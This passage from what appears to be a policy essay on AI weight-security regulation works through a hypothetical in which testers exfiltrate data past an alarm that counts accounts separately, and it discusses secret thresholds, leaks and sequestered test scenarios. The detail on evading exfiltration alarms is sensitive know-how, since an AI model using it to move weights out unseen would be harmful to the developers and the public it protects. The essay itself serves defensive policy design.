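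The developer's other argument is harder to settle, because it had followed its plan exactly and the regulator had approved that plan. The plan counted each account separately, but the annex limits the total data that leaves without approval, so the weights were less secure than the rule required. The panel therefore upholds the finding. But it seems unfair to punish a company for doing what an official accepted, so the panel rules that the regulator may not fine the developer for the period before the test. The developer still has to fix the fault by day 30, since it now knows about it.

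A rule should state in advance how far an approved plan protects a company if the plan turns out to be flawed. Protecting the company from a fine until a test reveals the fault seems a reasonable compromise. Permanent protection would make the regulator's mistake a permanent weakness, while companies with no protection would have less reason to describe their measures candidly.

On day 24, the developer changes its software to count all accounts together. The testers repeat the attack, and the alarm sounds at 500 megabytes. On day 27, the regulator publishes the company's name and the result: "Failed, then passed a second test. One serious finding, on detecting outgoing data. Repaired in 24 days." Readers learn that the fault existed and how quickly the company fixed it, but a thief can no longer exploit the fault.

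If the developer had missed the deadline, the regulator would have published the developer's name and the word "failed" on day 30, but not the type of finding, and the fine would have started that day. This would warn customers without pointing thieves to the alarm system. The regulator would also send the full finding to a legislative committee that could read it in private, so people outside the regulator would know about a long delay.

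### Remedies for the costs of secrecy

Developers could privately persuade the regulator to weaken the annex, for example by arguing that an alarm at 2 gigabytes would go off every hour during normal work. The risk may be greater in AI than in nuclear power because AI has fewer companies, and the largest employ many of the people who understand the systems.

After GAO criticised the nuclear regulator in 2006, its staff began giving senior managers their own assessment of the threat before collecting the industry's views. An AI regulator could do the same and keep a dated record of every number that changed afterwards. If the staff proposed 2 gigabytes and the final annex allowed 20, a reviewer could ask who had requested the change and why.

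Someone outside the regulator has to read that record. GAO did so for nuclear plants, but an audit done only when Congress asks could come years too late. A law could require an audit every two years and have the auditors publish how many thresholds the regulator had loosened after hearing from developers. With perhaps ten thresholds in the annex, disclosing that three were loosened and one was tightened would hardly help a thief.

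New firms face a different problem because, unlike established developers, they may choose their building, chips and software before they are allowed to read the annex. If a firm then discovers that its network cannot meet the alarm limit, it may have to rebuild the network. Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already find the security rules for defence contractors a significant barrier to entry.

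The regulator could let a firm apply to read the annex as soon as it has serious plans to train a large model, much as outside engineers can apply for restricted grid data. The time allowed for compliance should also start when the firm receives the annex. Letting more people read the annex adds risk, and a thief could set up a company just to apply. The regulator should check applicants' backgrounds and ask for evidence of their plans, such as a contract for computing power. It could also withhold the test scenarios from applicants, as it does from everyone else.

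Organisations that can read the requirements may still be unable to afford the work of meeting them. The US government has offered small defence contractors free advice and training, and the health department provides templates and interactive tools for HIPAA. Even with this help, smaller health care providers reported difficulty completing their risk assessments. For AI, free test teams might be more useful than another guide, but testers are scarce, so the regulator would have to ration them.

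Restricted numbers can also go out of date without anyone outside noticing. The chemical programme did not update its guidance for more than ten years, and an AI annex could become obsolete in one year. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. That should make new information about attacks available, but someone still has to turn it into new thresholds.

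An expiry date would force the regulator to revisit the annex. The electricity regulators' five-year limit shows how this can fail, because the documents are not released when the limit is reached. The temporary pipeline directives are a better example, since the TSA replaced its restricted text with a public one within about a year.

The duty should remain in force after the secrecy expires, so that developers' plans do not lapse as the chemical plants' did. The regulator could review the annex every six months and publish each old version a year after replacing it, unless it gave an outside reviewer a written reason for a delay. Researchers could then check whether the old numbers had been sensible. Attackers would learn little from a retired threshold, provided the regulator had changed it. If the alarm limit had stayed at 2 gigabytes through both versions, the regulator would have to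 keep that line restricted.

Leaks are the hardest drawback to remove, and the regulator should write the annex assuming one will happen. The regulator can replace a test scenario in a week and an alarm limit in a day. The developer's plan is harder to replace, so it should stay at the developer's premises, where inspectors can read it. Illinois will let developers impose the same condition on auditors.

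Test scenarios need the strictest protection, because a leak to the developer can spoil a test as easily as a leak to a thief. NIST's testing of AI models is a close parallel. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST programme, launched in July 2026, that measures models' performance on sequestered data, which NIST sets aside for the tests. A security regulator could keep a similar reserve of, say, 40 scenarios, use three in each inspection and then retire them. If the whole reserve leaked, the regulator would have to postpone some inspections while it wrote new scenarios, but the public duty and every developer's plan would stay in force.
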